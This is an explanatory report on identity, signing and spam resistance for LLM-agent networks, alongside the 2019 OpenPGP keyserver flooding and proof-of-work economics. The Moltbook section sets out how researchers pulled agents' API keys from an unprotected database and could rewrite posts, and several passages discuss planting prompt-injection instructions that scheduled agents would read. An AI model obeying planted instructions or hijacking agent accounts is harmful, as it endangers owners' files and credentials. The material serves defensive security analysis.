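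nonce-sense implemented the encryption. When agent A wants to talk to agent B privately, its software fetches B's profile and uses B's X25519 key to encrypt two things, a new secret key and the name of an unlisted room. It posts the result in B's mailbox as a signed message. Both agents then write in the unlisted room, encrypting every line with the secret key, and the server stores only text that it can't read.

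However, the profile is an ordinary note, so anyone can rewrite it. Suppose a stranger replaces B's X25519 key with their own. A then unknowingly encrypts the secret key for the stranger. The stranger picks up the message from B's mailbox, whose name is in the profile, decrypts it, and joins the unlisted room as B. B sees a message in its mailbox that it can't decrypt.

*technocore-signer-mcp* argues that leaving the profile unsigned is correct, because the profile means something only when signed messages verify against the DID inside it. This argument is reasonable for the DID, which a reader can also check against the note's address. It doesn't cover the X25519 key, because that key is connected to the DID only by appearing in the same note.

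B could fix this by signing the X25519 key with its Ed25519 key and adding the signature to the profile. A stranger could still delete the profile or restore an older one, but couldn't insert a key of their own. Neither the outline of the encryption scheme in *agent-chat* nor nonce-sense's summary of FLOP Labs' worked example includes such a signature. A can also require B to sign its replies in the unlisted room. This would expose the stranger, but only after they had read whatever A wrote first.

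Signing the first message to B's mailbox doesn't help A, because that signature identifies A to B. nonce-sense notes that encrypting a message correctly shows only that the sender knows a public key, and that the only evidence of who sent it is the signature the server checked.

Other notes have the same weakness. *technocore-py*, the client that reads temperature forecasts from notes, advises users to check the "did" field if they care where a forecast came from. But a forger who overwrites the note can copy the real forecaster's DID into that field, so the check works only if the note also contains a signature over the forecast.

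### Mailboxes that accept only signed messages

A room whose name starts with "mb-" is a mailbox, and the server refuses unsigned messages there. The recipient checks the mailbox like any other room. FLOP Labs uses rooms instead of notes for mailboxes because a second sender's message would overwrite the first one in a note.

In a mailbox, the recipient can ignore a sender by key, which is impossible in an open room where a spammer can type a new name each time. This works well against a sender who wants to keep a reputation, but not against a spammer, who can make a new key almost as easily as a new name. The recipient would do better to accept messages from known keys and treat everything else as unsolicited, but the server doesn't filter messages, so the agent has to.

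*agent-chat* raises the possibility of "postage", a payment for contacting a stranger, but says it doesn't exist. It warns agents that anyone who claims to have charged them for a message is lying.

For agents without keys, the manual suggests using an unlisted room as a mailbox. If spam arrives, the agent creates a new room and puts the new room's name in its profile. Anyone can read the profile, so the spammer can find the new room too. For the same reason, an unlisted mailbox that combines the two kinds of room stays out of the public directory but is no longer secret once the agent advertises it.

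### Rooms with an owner

An agent can own a room whose name starts with "d-". It claims the room by storing its DID in a special note, if no such note exists yet. Then only the owner and agents whose keys are on the owner's list can post, but anyone can still read. Nobody can own the lobby or any other ordinary room, so an agent can't take over a room where others already talk.

The documents differ on how to claim a room. The 30 August copy of *agent-chat* shows an unsigned request, whereas in the README FLOP Labs describes a signed one, which proves that the claimant holds the key. The signed version is better, because otherwise a stranger could assign a room to a made-up key and lock everyone out.

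Changes to the owner or the list require the owner's signature. Notes don't keep a history of old nonces, so the server keeps a counter for each owned room and refuses any change whose nonce isn't higher than the last one. Both kinds of change share this counter, so a client that claims a room and then sets the list has to use a higher nonce the second time.

Owned rooms provide much of what an account system would. A stranger can't post a false announcement there, flood the room to push out its history, or bury an old message to replay it. A team whose setup instructions are in an ordinary note could move them to an owned room, where a stranger couldn't replace them.

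Strangers can still change the topic that the directory shows beside the room. Ownership also expires. According to *technocore-py*, the server deletes any note, including the owner's, after seven days without a write. Posting in the room doesn't count as writing the note, so an active owner can lose the room without noticing. The room then becomes open to everyone, and a stranger may be able to claim it. An agent that trusts announcements because they appear in "d-releases" should therefore also check the DID on each message.

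Nobody can restore a lost private key, and *technocore-signer-mcp* warns that the identity is lost with it. If a thief copies the key, the owner can't cancel it, because the server has no list of cancelled keys. The owner can sign a message telling people to stop trusting the key, but the thief can use the same key to sign a denial.

### Errors in the key registry

On 25 August 2026 nonce-sense read all 5,118 readable notes in the "did" namespace and checked each one for a valid key stored in the right place. 634 of them, or 12.4%, were unusable:

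| Problem | Notes | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid key stored at the wrong address | 468 | 9.1% |
| No did:key in the note | 136 | 2.7% |
| Duplicate | 16 | 0.3% |
| Malformed key | 14 | 0.3% |

The most common error was storing the profile under something other than the hash of the DID. nonce-sense warns developers against one plausible mistake, using a lowercase piece of the DID. The server accepts the note without an error, so registration appears to have succeeded, but other agents look for the profile elsewhere. The agent's signed messages still work because the server doesn't use the registry to check them.

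nonce-sense also found that only about 11% of the registry advertised an X25519 key. Most registered agents therefore couldn't receive encrypted messages by the published method, and the risk of a stranger replacing an encryption key applied to a minority.

nonce-sense is itself an agent on the network, registered there and promoting its own client as one that avoids these mistakes. It had a reason to look for errors, although it published the program it used, so others can repeat the count. By 1 September the registry had grown so much that the earlier notes amounted to only about 5% of it, and nonce-sense cautions against applying the old percentages to the larger registry. The earlier notes aren't a random sample either, since they belonged to whoever had registered before the namespace filled up.

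The audit could establish only that a note was well formed. Anyone can write a correct profile for someone else's key, or replace the mailbox in an existing one, and the note would still pass the audit. The size of the registry is also not a reliable count of agents, since a single network address could have written all of that week's new notes in a little over two days.

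## The OpenPGP keyservers: signed data that anyone could append to

On Technocore, a spammer can sign messages as easily as anyone else. A similar problem did more damage to OpenPGP users in June 2019, when somebody attached tens of thousands of signatures to the public keys of two well-known OpenPGP contributors. Encryption programs that downloaded those keys became very slow or refused to store them. No LLM agents were involved, and the attacker needed no password because the keyservers accepted additions from anyone.

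### What a keyserver stored

OpenPGP is a standard for encrypting and signing email, files and software, which many people use through the program GnuPG. To encrypt a message to someone, a sender needs that person's public key, which they can look up in a public database called a keyserver. According to *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver*, Brian LaMacchia developed the first keyserver at MIT in 1994, and people exchanged keys with it by email.

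A keyserver entry, or certificate, holds a public key, the names and email addresses it supposedly belongs to, and a list of signatures. The owner's signatures, called self-signatures, tie the names to the key. The owner also uses them to announce changes such as a revocation, which means that other people should stop trusting the key. Third parties add signatures to vouch that the key is the owner's.

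Robert J. Hansen, who maintains the GnuPG FAQ and was one of the two people attacked, explains how this vouching works in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*. Suppose he wants to write to H. Peter Anvin and finds several certificates in Anvin's name. His friend John Hawley has met Anvin and signed the right one. Hansen has already checked Hawley's key in person, so he picks the certificate with Hawley's signature. OpenPGP users call this the web of trust.

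For this to work, Hawley has to be able to add something to Anvin's certificate. The keyservers let anyone do this without Anvin's approval. They also let anyone upload a new certificate in anybody's name. Sequoia-PGP's *Hagrid* (2019), a post by another OpenPGP software project, argues that this would have been fine if people had used keyservers only to update keys they already knew. In practice, many treated them as a telephone book and assumed that somebody had vetted the entries.

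The standard keyserver software was SKS (Synchronizing Key Server). *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* (Gillmor, 2023) notes that SKS did not check signatures at all, so readers had to check them themselves.

### Why nothing was ever deleted

The designers made the keyservers append-only, meaning that nothing could be deleted, because they feared censorship. Hansen, who took part in the discussions in the early 1990s, recalls worrying that a repressive government would force an operator to replace someone's certificate with one the government had chosen. Servers in different countries regularly compared their contents, and a server that had lost or altered a certificate copied the missing material back from the others.

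This worked without anyone having to judge whether a deletion was legitimate, but it also meant that an operator couldn't clean up spam. If one server removed a bogus signature, the others would send it back. Removing it for good would have required every operator to apply the same filter, and no central authority existed to organise that. SKS was also hard to change. Yaron Minsky had written it in an unusual dialect of an uncommon programming language to demonstrate an algorithm from his doctoral thesis, and Hansen says nobody in the keyserver community felt qualified to overhaul it.

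Strangers couldn't remove the genuine data from a keyserver, but their additions became part of the owner's certificate, and anyone who wanted the key had to download them all.

People had known about the weakness for over a decade. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* mentions published tools for abusing it and a proof of concept that used the keyservers to store files. Someone had attached about 5,000 signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer, more than a year earlier.

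### The flooding of June 2019

Daniel Kahn Gillmor, who was also attacked, dates the flooding of his certificate to about 18 June 2019, while Hansen places the attacks in the last week of June. Gillmor's certificate grew to 17 MiB, with about 55,000 added signatures. Hansen's had almost 150,000, roughly the most the keyserver network could handle. In a mailing-list message on 30 June, Hansen (2019) named a third victim, Kristian Fiskerstrand, who maintained the shared address for the keyservers.

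The effect on someone who downloaded a flooded certificate depended on how GnuPG stored keys. The newer format limited each certificate to 5 MiB, which the developers had set to prevent this sort of attack. Gillmor (2019), in *gpg drops flooded certificates entirely if the certficate is too large*, reported that GnuPG therefore rejected his certificate, though its confusing summary counted one key as imported and one as not imported. The rejection also blocked any new expiry date, replacement key or revocation in the download.

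The older format had no such limit, so GnuPG stored the whole certificate and then became extremely slow. When the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the problem, the import alone took more than ten minutes of processor time. Gillmor then tried a routine task, and verifying his signature on a labelled version of some software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of well under one second. Hansen points out that people could hit the problem while looking at a key other than the flooded one. If Hawley asked GnuPG to verify Hansen's signature on Anvin's certificate, GnuPG also had to process Hansen's flooded certificate.

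Rejecting the certificate may be the more dangerous failure, although it sounds milder. If a thief steals a private key and the owner publishes a revocation, the thief can flood the certificate so that other people's software never receives the revocation. Those people then go on trusting the stolen key.

The attack mostly affected people who followed expert advice to refresh their keys regularly. In *Community Impact of OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor writes that his friends and colleagues had his certificate because they corresponded with him, and they downloaded the flooded version when they refreshed their keys. He knew at least half a dozen people who had lost hours of work. Some feared they could no longer read their encrypted email, although the attack didn't permanently destroy data or let the attacker run code. Gillmor (2019) also warned in *gpg has a serious performance problem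 on flooded certificates* that computers that fetched keys on a schedule could come under heavy load.

Hansen was more worried about Linux systems, which commonly use GnuPG to check that software updates are genuine. If someone flooded a vendor's certificate, an administrator who refreshed it could no longer install updates. Neither man reports that this happened. Hansen also expected that people who never update GnuPG would eventually import a flooded certificate and see GnuPG stop working for no apparent reason. Some of them were still asking for help with version 1.2.

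### A valid signature can still be spam

GnuPG logged that it left 54,614 signatures on Gillmor's certificate unchecked because it didn't have the signers' keys. Nobody seems to have established whether any were valid, and some may have been random data in the right format.

Checking the signatures would not have solved the problem, because an attacker can generate a new key and use it to sign Gillmor's certificate 54,614 times, and every signature will be valid. Like a did:key signature on Technocore, each would prove only that the holder of some key made it. Gillmor's draft distinguishes the validity of a signature from the truth of the statement it covers. A signature can also be both valid and truthful without the certificate's owner wanting it there.

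The attack was cheap because readers paid most of the cost:

17 MiB = 17,825,792 bytes

17,825,792 ÷ 54,614 ≈ 326 bytes per signature

A program that makes 1,000 signatures a second could produce them all in less than a minute. The attacker would upload them once, to keyservers that required no payment or proof of work. Every reader would have to download 17 MiB, and readers with the older format would also spend processor time whenever they used the key. An automated job that verifies 20 of Gillmor's software signatures, at 145 seconds each, would take about 48 minutes of processor time.

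Keyservers could check signatures before accepting them, which would keep out random data and move some of the work from readers to operators. But if a server accepts keys from anyone, an attacker can upload their own key, and spam signed with it will pass the check. Gillmor's draft discusses accepting signatures only from keys connected to a trusted starting group, but notes that a single stolen key in that group would let an attacker flood the rest. It also discusses limiting uploads by network address, as Technocore does.

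Limiting the size of each certificate doesn't stop an attacker from uploading thousands of small certificates that all claim to belong to alice@example.org. Each may be well-formed, but anyone looking for Alice's real key has to sort through them all.

### GnuPG ignores other people's signatures

Koch's first response was an optional setting that made GnuPG import only self-signatures. Gillmor objected that the setting would help only users who knew about it, so Koch made GnuPG retry automatically, importing only self-signatures, whenever a certificate was too large. GnuPG 2.2.17 went further by ignoring all third-party signatures from keyservers by default, as Koch (2019) announced on 9 July in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*.

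Self-signatures are safer to accept because GnuPG can check them using the public key in the same certificate. A stranger can add fake ones, which take time to check, but GnuPG can then discard them.

The change gave up the web of trust. With the new default, Hansen would download Anvin's certificate without Hawley's signature and couldn't tell it from an impostor's. Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)* (2019) reproduces the note that accompanied the change, in which Koch acknowledged this loss. The day after the release, a developer of Arch, a version of Linux, filed a bug report, Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*. Pacman is the program that installs Arch's software. Arch changed its own copy of GnuPG a day later.

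Gillmor also found a gap in the automatic retry. An attacker could pad a certificate to just under 5 MiB. GnuPG would store it in full, and a later revocation would push it over the limit. If GnuPG then removed every third-party signature, a hostile keyserver could erase signatures the user relied on. If it kept them, the revocation wouldn't fit. Koch saw no easy fix, but suggested reserving space for revocations, much as Unix systems keep part of a disk free for the administrator.

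### A keyserver that asks the owner

A more thorough remedy was the new keyserver keys.openpgp.org, which developers from several OpenPGP projects had launched on 12 June 2019, about a week before the flooding. Anyone can upload a certificate, and the server publishes the key and any revocation if they pass a cryptographic check. It publishes an email address only after someone with access to that inbox confirms it, and the owner can withdraw the address at any time. Each address can belong to only one key, so nobody can hide Alice's key among thousands of others that list her address.

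By default, the server doesn't publish third-party signatures. It later made an exception for signatures that the certificate's owner has approved with their own key. Hawley can still vouch for Anvin, but Anvin has to approve the signature before readers see it. This keeps the web of trust possible and prevents strangers from flooding a certificate, but the owner's software has to support the extra approval step.

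This exception didn't exist when the server launched. Górny (2019), a Gentoo Linux developer, argued in the message *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org* that removing third-party signatures entirely defeated the purpose of OpenPGP. In the same discussion, Koch (2019) objected to relying on one central distributor, which could fail, deny service or spy on its users. A similar concern was the original reason for append-only storage. The operator of a single keyserver can't forge a self-signature, but a government could pressure the operator to withhold a revocation, with no other servers to restore it.

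Email confirmation is also only as secure as the inbox. Gillmor's draft warns that on some keyservers of this kind, an attacker with access to someone's email could replace their certificate.

The new server and GnuPG didn't work well together either. If a key's owner hasn't confirmed an email address, keys.openpgp.org sends the key without one. GnuPG rejects a key that has no name or address, even when the download contains a revocation. The keys.openpgp.org team wrote a fix in June 2019, and Debian and several other distributors of GnuPG adopted it, but the GnuPG project rejected it in March 2020.

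### The end of the SKS pool

Most users reached the old keyservers through a pool, a shared internet address that directed each request to one of many volunteers' servers. Fiskerstrand's pool stopped working on 21 June 2021. Fleisher (2021), in *Re: shutdown of pgpkeys.co.uk and pgpkeys.uk*, quotes a notice on the pool's website that attributed the shutdown to "even more GDPR takedown requests". The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal information erased (A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude, *SKS Key Servers Gone*, 2021). Certificates usually contain names and email addresses, and SKS, which was designed to resist governments, had no way to delete them.

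Gallagher (2021), a volunteer who ran a keyserver, had received none of the requests, while Fiskerstrand had received many, which Gallagher attributed to the pool's domain. Other people's automated systems also depended on that domain. In *gpg: keyserver receive failed*, Polcyn (2021) reported that a software build job at Google had started failing that morning because it could no longer find the pool.

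The keyserver network kept running after its shared address disappeared, although people often describe this as the end of the network. According to a message on the mailing list gnupg-users (2025), the remaining operators moved to newer software, Hockeypuck. The old software couldn't handle deletion requests or flooded keys. By January 2025 the network had 21 public servers, down from more than 100 at its peak.

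Strangers could still cause trouble on public keyservers after the pool closed. Bartel (2022), in *g10/import.c*, found that GnuPG could no longer import the German eID certification key from keyserver.ubuntu.com. Somebody had attached a signature containing a "suggestion for improvement" in German, then another with more than 10,000 bytes of data, which exceeded GnuPG's limit for a single signature. GnuPG had been ignoring third-party signatures from keyservers for almost three years by then, but it apparently had to read each one before discarding it, and the import failed during that read.

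## Bulletin: a message board that requires a key and a small computation

Bulletin, a public message board for LLM agents run by the developer Zain Dana Harper, requires each new writer to generate a key and complete a proof of work before posting. By contrast, the person who flooded the OpenPGP keyservers needed almost no resources to do so, and creating a new name on Technocore requires none. Anyone can read Bulletin without registering.

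### Registering and posting

As Harper explains in *Bulletin live*, an agent joins in four steps:

1. It generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its own machine.
2. It fetches a challenge from the server and solves a 20-bit proof of work.
3. It submits its public key.
4. From then on it signs every request, using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth.

Harper provides a program that does all this with one command. The server stores only public keys. Harper rules out a browser sign-up form because the site would have to hold a key on the user's behalf. People can join by running the same program, and the server can't distinguish their keys from those held by agents.

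A fetch-only agent can read Bulletin but, unlike on Technocore, can't post there.

Every post shows its writer's tier, and a new key starts on probation, which warns readers that the writer has no history on the board. But an attacker can register a batch of keys in advance and wait for probation to end or, if ending it requires good posts, have a language model write harmless ones for as long as necessary.

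Harper acknowledges that the board doesn't detect prompt injection, so readers should treat every post as untrusted. A post doesn't prove that its content is true, that two agents are distinct parties, or that a handle belongs to whoever it names. Agents write their own handles and biographies and report which model they use.

The board also lists open work, mostly checks that need a second machine, such as running a program on another operating system. It counts the reports agents post in reply, but Harper warns that these are only claims people typed.

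Harper tells readers not to act on a post, fetch an address it mentions or install anything it offers. An agent could do almost none of the open work without fetching or running something, so its operator has to decide which requests are exceptions.

### What 20 bits cost

A 20-bit proof of work is normally a puzzle like Douceur's, with 20 zero bits. As *bitcoin proof of work* (2025) explains, n zero bits take 2ⁿ attempts on average:

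2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts

time for one identity = 1,048,576 ÷ hashes per second

The number of attempts needed for a single identity varies by chance. Half of all searches finish within about 727,000 attempts, but one in twenty takes more than three times the average. Over 100,000 identities, these differences average out.

Harper doesn't name the hash function in *Bulletin live*. The table uses SHA-256, a common choice, and for comparison scrypt, which is designed to be slow and use a lot of memory. The speeds are assumed round numbers, not measurements.

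| Assumed setup | Hashes per second | One identity | 100,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow script, SHA-256 | 100,000 | 10.5 seconds | 12.1 days |
| Fast program on a laptop, SHA-256 | 10 million | 0.1 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| Graphics card, SHA-256 | 5 billion | 0.0002 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Laptop, scrypt | 1,000 | 17.5 minutes | 3.3 years |

A graphics card could probably solve the puzzles in less time than it would take to send the 100,000 registration requests. Harper writes that the puzzle "prices a throwaway identity and does not resist a funded adversary". If the board uses SHA-256, an ordinary laptop could solve the puzzles in an afternoon, so an adversary would need little funding.

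Harper could require more bits. At 30 bits, each identity would take 1,024 times as much work, so the graphics card would need six hours to make its 100,000 identities, but an honest newcomer with the slow script would need three hours to make one. Changing the hash function may work better. Cyberia's *pow bot deterrent*, a tool that website owners use against automated visitors, uses scrypt because special hardware speeds it up less than it speeds up SHA-256. An operator who chose scrypt would set fewer than 20 bits, since few newcomers would wait the 17 minutes that 20 bits would take.

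A writer solves one puzzle per key and can then post without solving another. The requirement therefore hinders someone who needs a new name for every message more than it hinders someone who sends ten thousand messages under one name.

### Why cheap new names weaken a reputation

Readers could record which keys posted false reports and ignore those keys. This deters people only if losing a key harms them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what happens when it doesn't.

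In each round of the model, the members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

When names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and this is enough to keep people honest. If anyone can easily get a new name, a cheat can take the 2 points, discard the old name and come back as a newcomer, so the community has to make being a newcomer unpleasant. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will be established members in the next round.

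This is unfair to real newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. But Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of the members leave and new ones replace them each round, the best average score is about

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 when names are permanent. If a tenth of the members change each round, this comes to 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. A board with many new arrivals loses more.

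Bulletin marks new keys as on probation, and readers can impose dues of this kind by giving those keys less weight. The dues have to outweigh what an attacker gains by misbehaving, and a reader who ignores the mark imposes none.

An entry fee could replace the dues and let members trust newcomers from the start. Friedman and Resnick object that people differ in what they can afford. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy members than to poor ones, so a fee that deters the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. Proof of work may be worse in this respect, because the graphics card in the table is 50,000 times as fast as the slow script. The work is also wasted, whereas a fee in money goes to somebody.

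They preferred to give each person one identifier per community, which the person could never replace. An intermediary would check who the applicant was and then sign the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a paper inside a sealed envelope by writing on the outside if the envelope is lined with carbon paper. The intermediary would know that Ann had an identifier but not which one. For a board like Bulletin, somebody would first have to decide whether to allow one identifier per agent, per company or per person.

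### Charging for every message

Proof of work began as a way to limit spam. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first perform a computation, as evidence that the message was worth reading. A few seconds of computing wouldn't bother someone who sends ten emails a day, but a spammer who sends millions couldn't keep up.

Adam Back later independently invented a similar system, hashcash. The sender hashes a string that must contain the recipient's address and the time, so the recipient can refuse a solution that was made for somebody else, is old, or has already been used. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco show a hashcash stamp from 2020 with 20 zero bits, the same number that Bulletin requires. A Bulletin user does this computation once, whereas a hashcash user repeats it for every email.

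In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam while still allowing legitimate email. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each machine cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want to earn another $1 from it. Spammers had charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email in the past, and they thought that price could return. At that price, the spammer has to send 2,000 emails per machine per day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to keep a machine from sending that many.

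They considered it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers, taken over with viruses. If spammers control a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of the 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day means limiting each machine to 250 spam emails a day. The puzzle therefore has to take 346 seconds.

| | Bought computers | A million hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
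| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average legitimate sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers who sent more than this margin allows | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The margin for bought computers would be 33, but Laurie and Clayton divided it by four because spammers would buy faster machines than ordinary people own. The last row comes from one day's records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Its percentages understate the problem because many people switch on their computers shortly before they send a batch of emails. Counted by the hour, the puzzles would have delayed 5% to 13% of users. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the plan was unworkable because the gap between honest senders and spammers was far too small. The email expert John Levine reported in *Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon* (2009) that Dwork had told him she no longer thought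 it would work either.

### Charging strangers more

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accepted this argument against giving everyone an equally difficult puzzle and proposed making the difficulty depend on the sender's history. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender has to spend 350 seconds on each of the first 14 emails. If a filter finds no spam among them, the time drops to 10 seconds per email. Whenever the filter detects spam, the time returns to 350 seconds for each of the next 14 emails.

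They simulated this scheme in *When Proof of Work Works* (2006). With a filter that caught 99% of spam, a spammer paid an average of 349 seconds per email. A legitimate sender whose emails the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the time paid 52 seconds. A short calculation gives nearly the same figures. If the filter flags each email with probability p, the price is high whenever it has flagged at least one of the previous 14, so after the first 14 emails:

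average cost = 10 + 340 × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁴) seconds

This comes to about 55 seconds for p = 1% and 350 seconds for p = 99%. Even a filter that catches 30% of spam makes the spammer compute for about 348 seconds, because it will almost always have caught at least one of the last 14 emails. Changing addresses doesn't help the spammer, since every new address starts with the long computation. This computation serves as the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

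The scheme suits email better than a board for agents because it needs a filter that recognises bad messages, and Bulletin has none for prompt injection. If a filter never detects planted instructions, the attacker soon has to do only the same small computation as everyone else.

Volume also matters much less to an attacker who targets agents than to a spammer. Laurie and Clayton put the response rate to spam at about 0.003%, or one sale for every 33,000 emails, so requiring even a small computation for each email can make spam unprofitable. A planted instruction may need to work only once, and posting it would take less than six minutes of computing under Liu and Camp's most demanding requirement.

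### Requests signed with a key that a site can look up

Web Bot Auth, the method Bulletin uses for signing requests, lets websites recognise automated visitors. The draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, May 2025) explains why existing methods are inadequate. A visiting program can state its name in the "User-Agent" field, but anyone can enter any name there. A company can publish its network addresses, but many companies rent theirs from the same cloud providers. A company could also agree on a password with each website, which is impractical beyond a few partners.

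Under the draft, a company that runs agents publishes its public keys in a directory on its own domain, say signer.example.com. When one of its agents requests a page, the following happens:

1. The agent's software signs the name of the website, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. It should also include a nonce and the address of the directory.
2. It sends the signature and these details in extra lines at the top of the request.
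3. The website looks for the key among those it already knows. If it doesn't have the key, it can fetch the directory from signer.example.com.
4. It checks the signature and decides how to treat the visitor.

The signature covers the website's name, so nobody can reuse it on another site, unlike a Technocore signature, which can be reused on other copies of Technocore. Meunier recommends that the signature expire within 24 hours, which prevents anyone from replaying a request months later. To detect a replay before then, the website has to remember nonces, and the draft leaves this to the website.

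The draft doesn't require the signature to cover the text of a post. Many websites sit behind a proxy, and Meunier warns that a malicious proxy could replay a signature it has seen. If the signature doesn't cover the text, the proxy could also attach it to a different message. A website that accepts posts should therefore require agents to sign a hash of the text too, which the underlying standard for signed requests allows.

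### A company's key and a key made a minute ago

Both kinds of key can produce a valid signature in Web Bot Auth, but only a key from a company's directory connects the request to whoever controls that domain. The website can then complain to the company, limit all its agents together or block them, and a company with paying customers would lose something if its agents were limited or blocked. If an agent generated its own key a minute ago, the website can learn only whether the same key is used again. Blocking that key achieves little if the agent can replace it in a tenth of a second.

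Bulletin accepts keys that agents made themselves, so its use of Web Bot Auth doesn't mean that a known company is responsible for a post. Harper also mentions a "checked host", which records who runs an agent but not how the agent behaves.

A company's key doesn't identify the user who told the agent what to write. To protect privacy, the draft forbids tying a key to a particular person. If thousands of customers use agents that sign with one key, a website can't tell a spammer among them from the rest. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes a partial remedy for customers of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. Each customer's agents would sign with their own key, so a website could block one customer without blocking all of AgentCore.

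The website also has to decide which domains to trust. Anyone can buy a domain with a respectable name and publish keys there. This is a bigger obstacle than Bulletin's puzzle, but a domain costs only a few dollars, which won't stop a serious impostor. Cloudflare proposed registries, which are lists of directory addresses that anyone can compile and any website can import. These would make keys easier to find, but a website would still have to choose whose list to use. Meunier had already pointed out that somebody has to control what goes on a public list.

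ZenBin, a service where agents publish pages, send each other messages and store private notes, also uses keys instead of accounts. Only the key that created a page can change it, so a stranger can't replace a team's setup instructions as they could in a Technocore note. The signature covers a hash of the content, and readers can fetch the details they need to check authorship themselves. The free plan allows 100 new pages a month, but this won't limit a spammer who can start again with a new key.

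## Moltbook: accounts on top of a database anyone could change

Moltbook, a social network for LLM agents that opened in late January 2026, gave each agent an account and a secret key for posting. However, the site's database was open to the public. Anyone could read every agent's key until late on 31 January and rewrite any post until shortly after midnight that night.

### How posting was meant to work

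The site resembles the discussion forum Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote. The votes add up to a score called karma. People are only meant to watch. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. According to The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*, OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and can access the owner's files and messaging apps.

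An owner sends the agent a sign-up link. The agent registers through the site's API, the interface that programs use, and receives an API key, a long secret string. The owner then claims the agent through an account on X, according to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*. From then on, the agent sends its key with every request, and the server treats whoever presents the key as that agent. This is simpler than the signatures on Bulletin but less safe, because the server receives the secret itself each time and has to store something to compare it with.

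When an agent joins, it installs instructions that include a routine called a heartbeat. Shemesh, who describes these files on a personal website, writes that every few hours the agent looks for new versions of its instructions, checks private messages, browses the feed and decides whether to post. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* gives the interval as 30 minutes. Either way, the agents read strangers' posts on a schedule, on machines that hold their owners' files. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) had already picked OpenClaw as the project most likely to cause something like the Challenger space shuttle disaster, because of prompt injection.

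### A public key and no rules

Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, has said that he didn't write any of its code and that AI produced it from his design. The site stored its data with Supabase, which hosts databases that web pages can query directly. These queries require a key, which is public because the page runs in the visitor's browser. The key is safe to publish because it only identifies the project, and row-level rules in the database control what each caller may do. For example, the rules might let anyone read posts but let an agent change only its own.

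Moltbook had no such rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a cloud security company, describes how its researchers discovered this within minutes:

1. They opened the site as ordinary visitors and found the database's address and public key in a JavaScript file that their browser had downloaded.
2. They asked the database for the names and API keys of three agents. With proper rules in place it would have returned an empty list or an error, but it returned the keys.
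3. They asked for tables that didn't exist, and the error messages suggested the names of tables that did. A further query for the database's structure completed the list.

The tables held about 4.75 million records, including about 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of these conversations, agents had shared their keys for other services, such as OpenAI, in plain text, so the leak also exposed accounts on those services.

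The table of owners listed just over 17,000 people. Wiz also found 29,631 email addresses from sign-ups for a planned developer product. The two tables together have more entries than the 35,000 addresses in the headline figure, so many owners may have had no address on file, or some people may have appeared in both.

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported it before Wiz published its findings. O'Reilly told 404 Media that the public key gave access to every agent's secret key, the codes used to claim agents, and the records of who owned them. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that 404 Media confirmed the exposure itself. The exposure is well established, but the detailed numbers come only from Wiz. If two parties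 found the flaw separately within days of the launch, others may have found it without reporting it.

### Three hours of repairs

Wiz contacted Schlicht through X on the evening of 31 January. The repair took just under three hours from the first detailed report, because fixing one set of tables kept revealing others:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
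| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks these edits |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more exposed tables, including the 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

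For 75 minutes, from 23:29 to 00:44, strangers could no longer fetch the agents' keys but could still rewrite the agents' posts. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a notice about the test. The next fix prevented Wiz from restoring the original, and Moltbook deleted the post a few hours later. An agent whose heartbeat runs every 30 minutes would have read the site two or three times during those 75 minutes.

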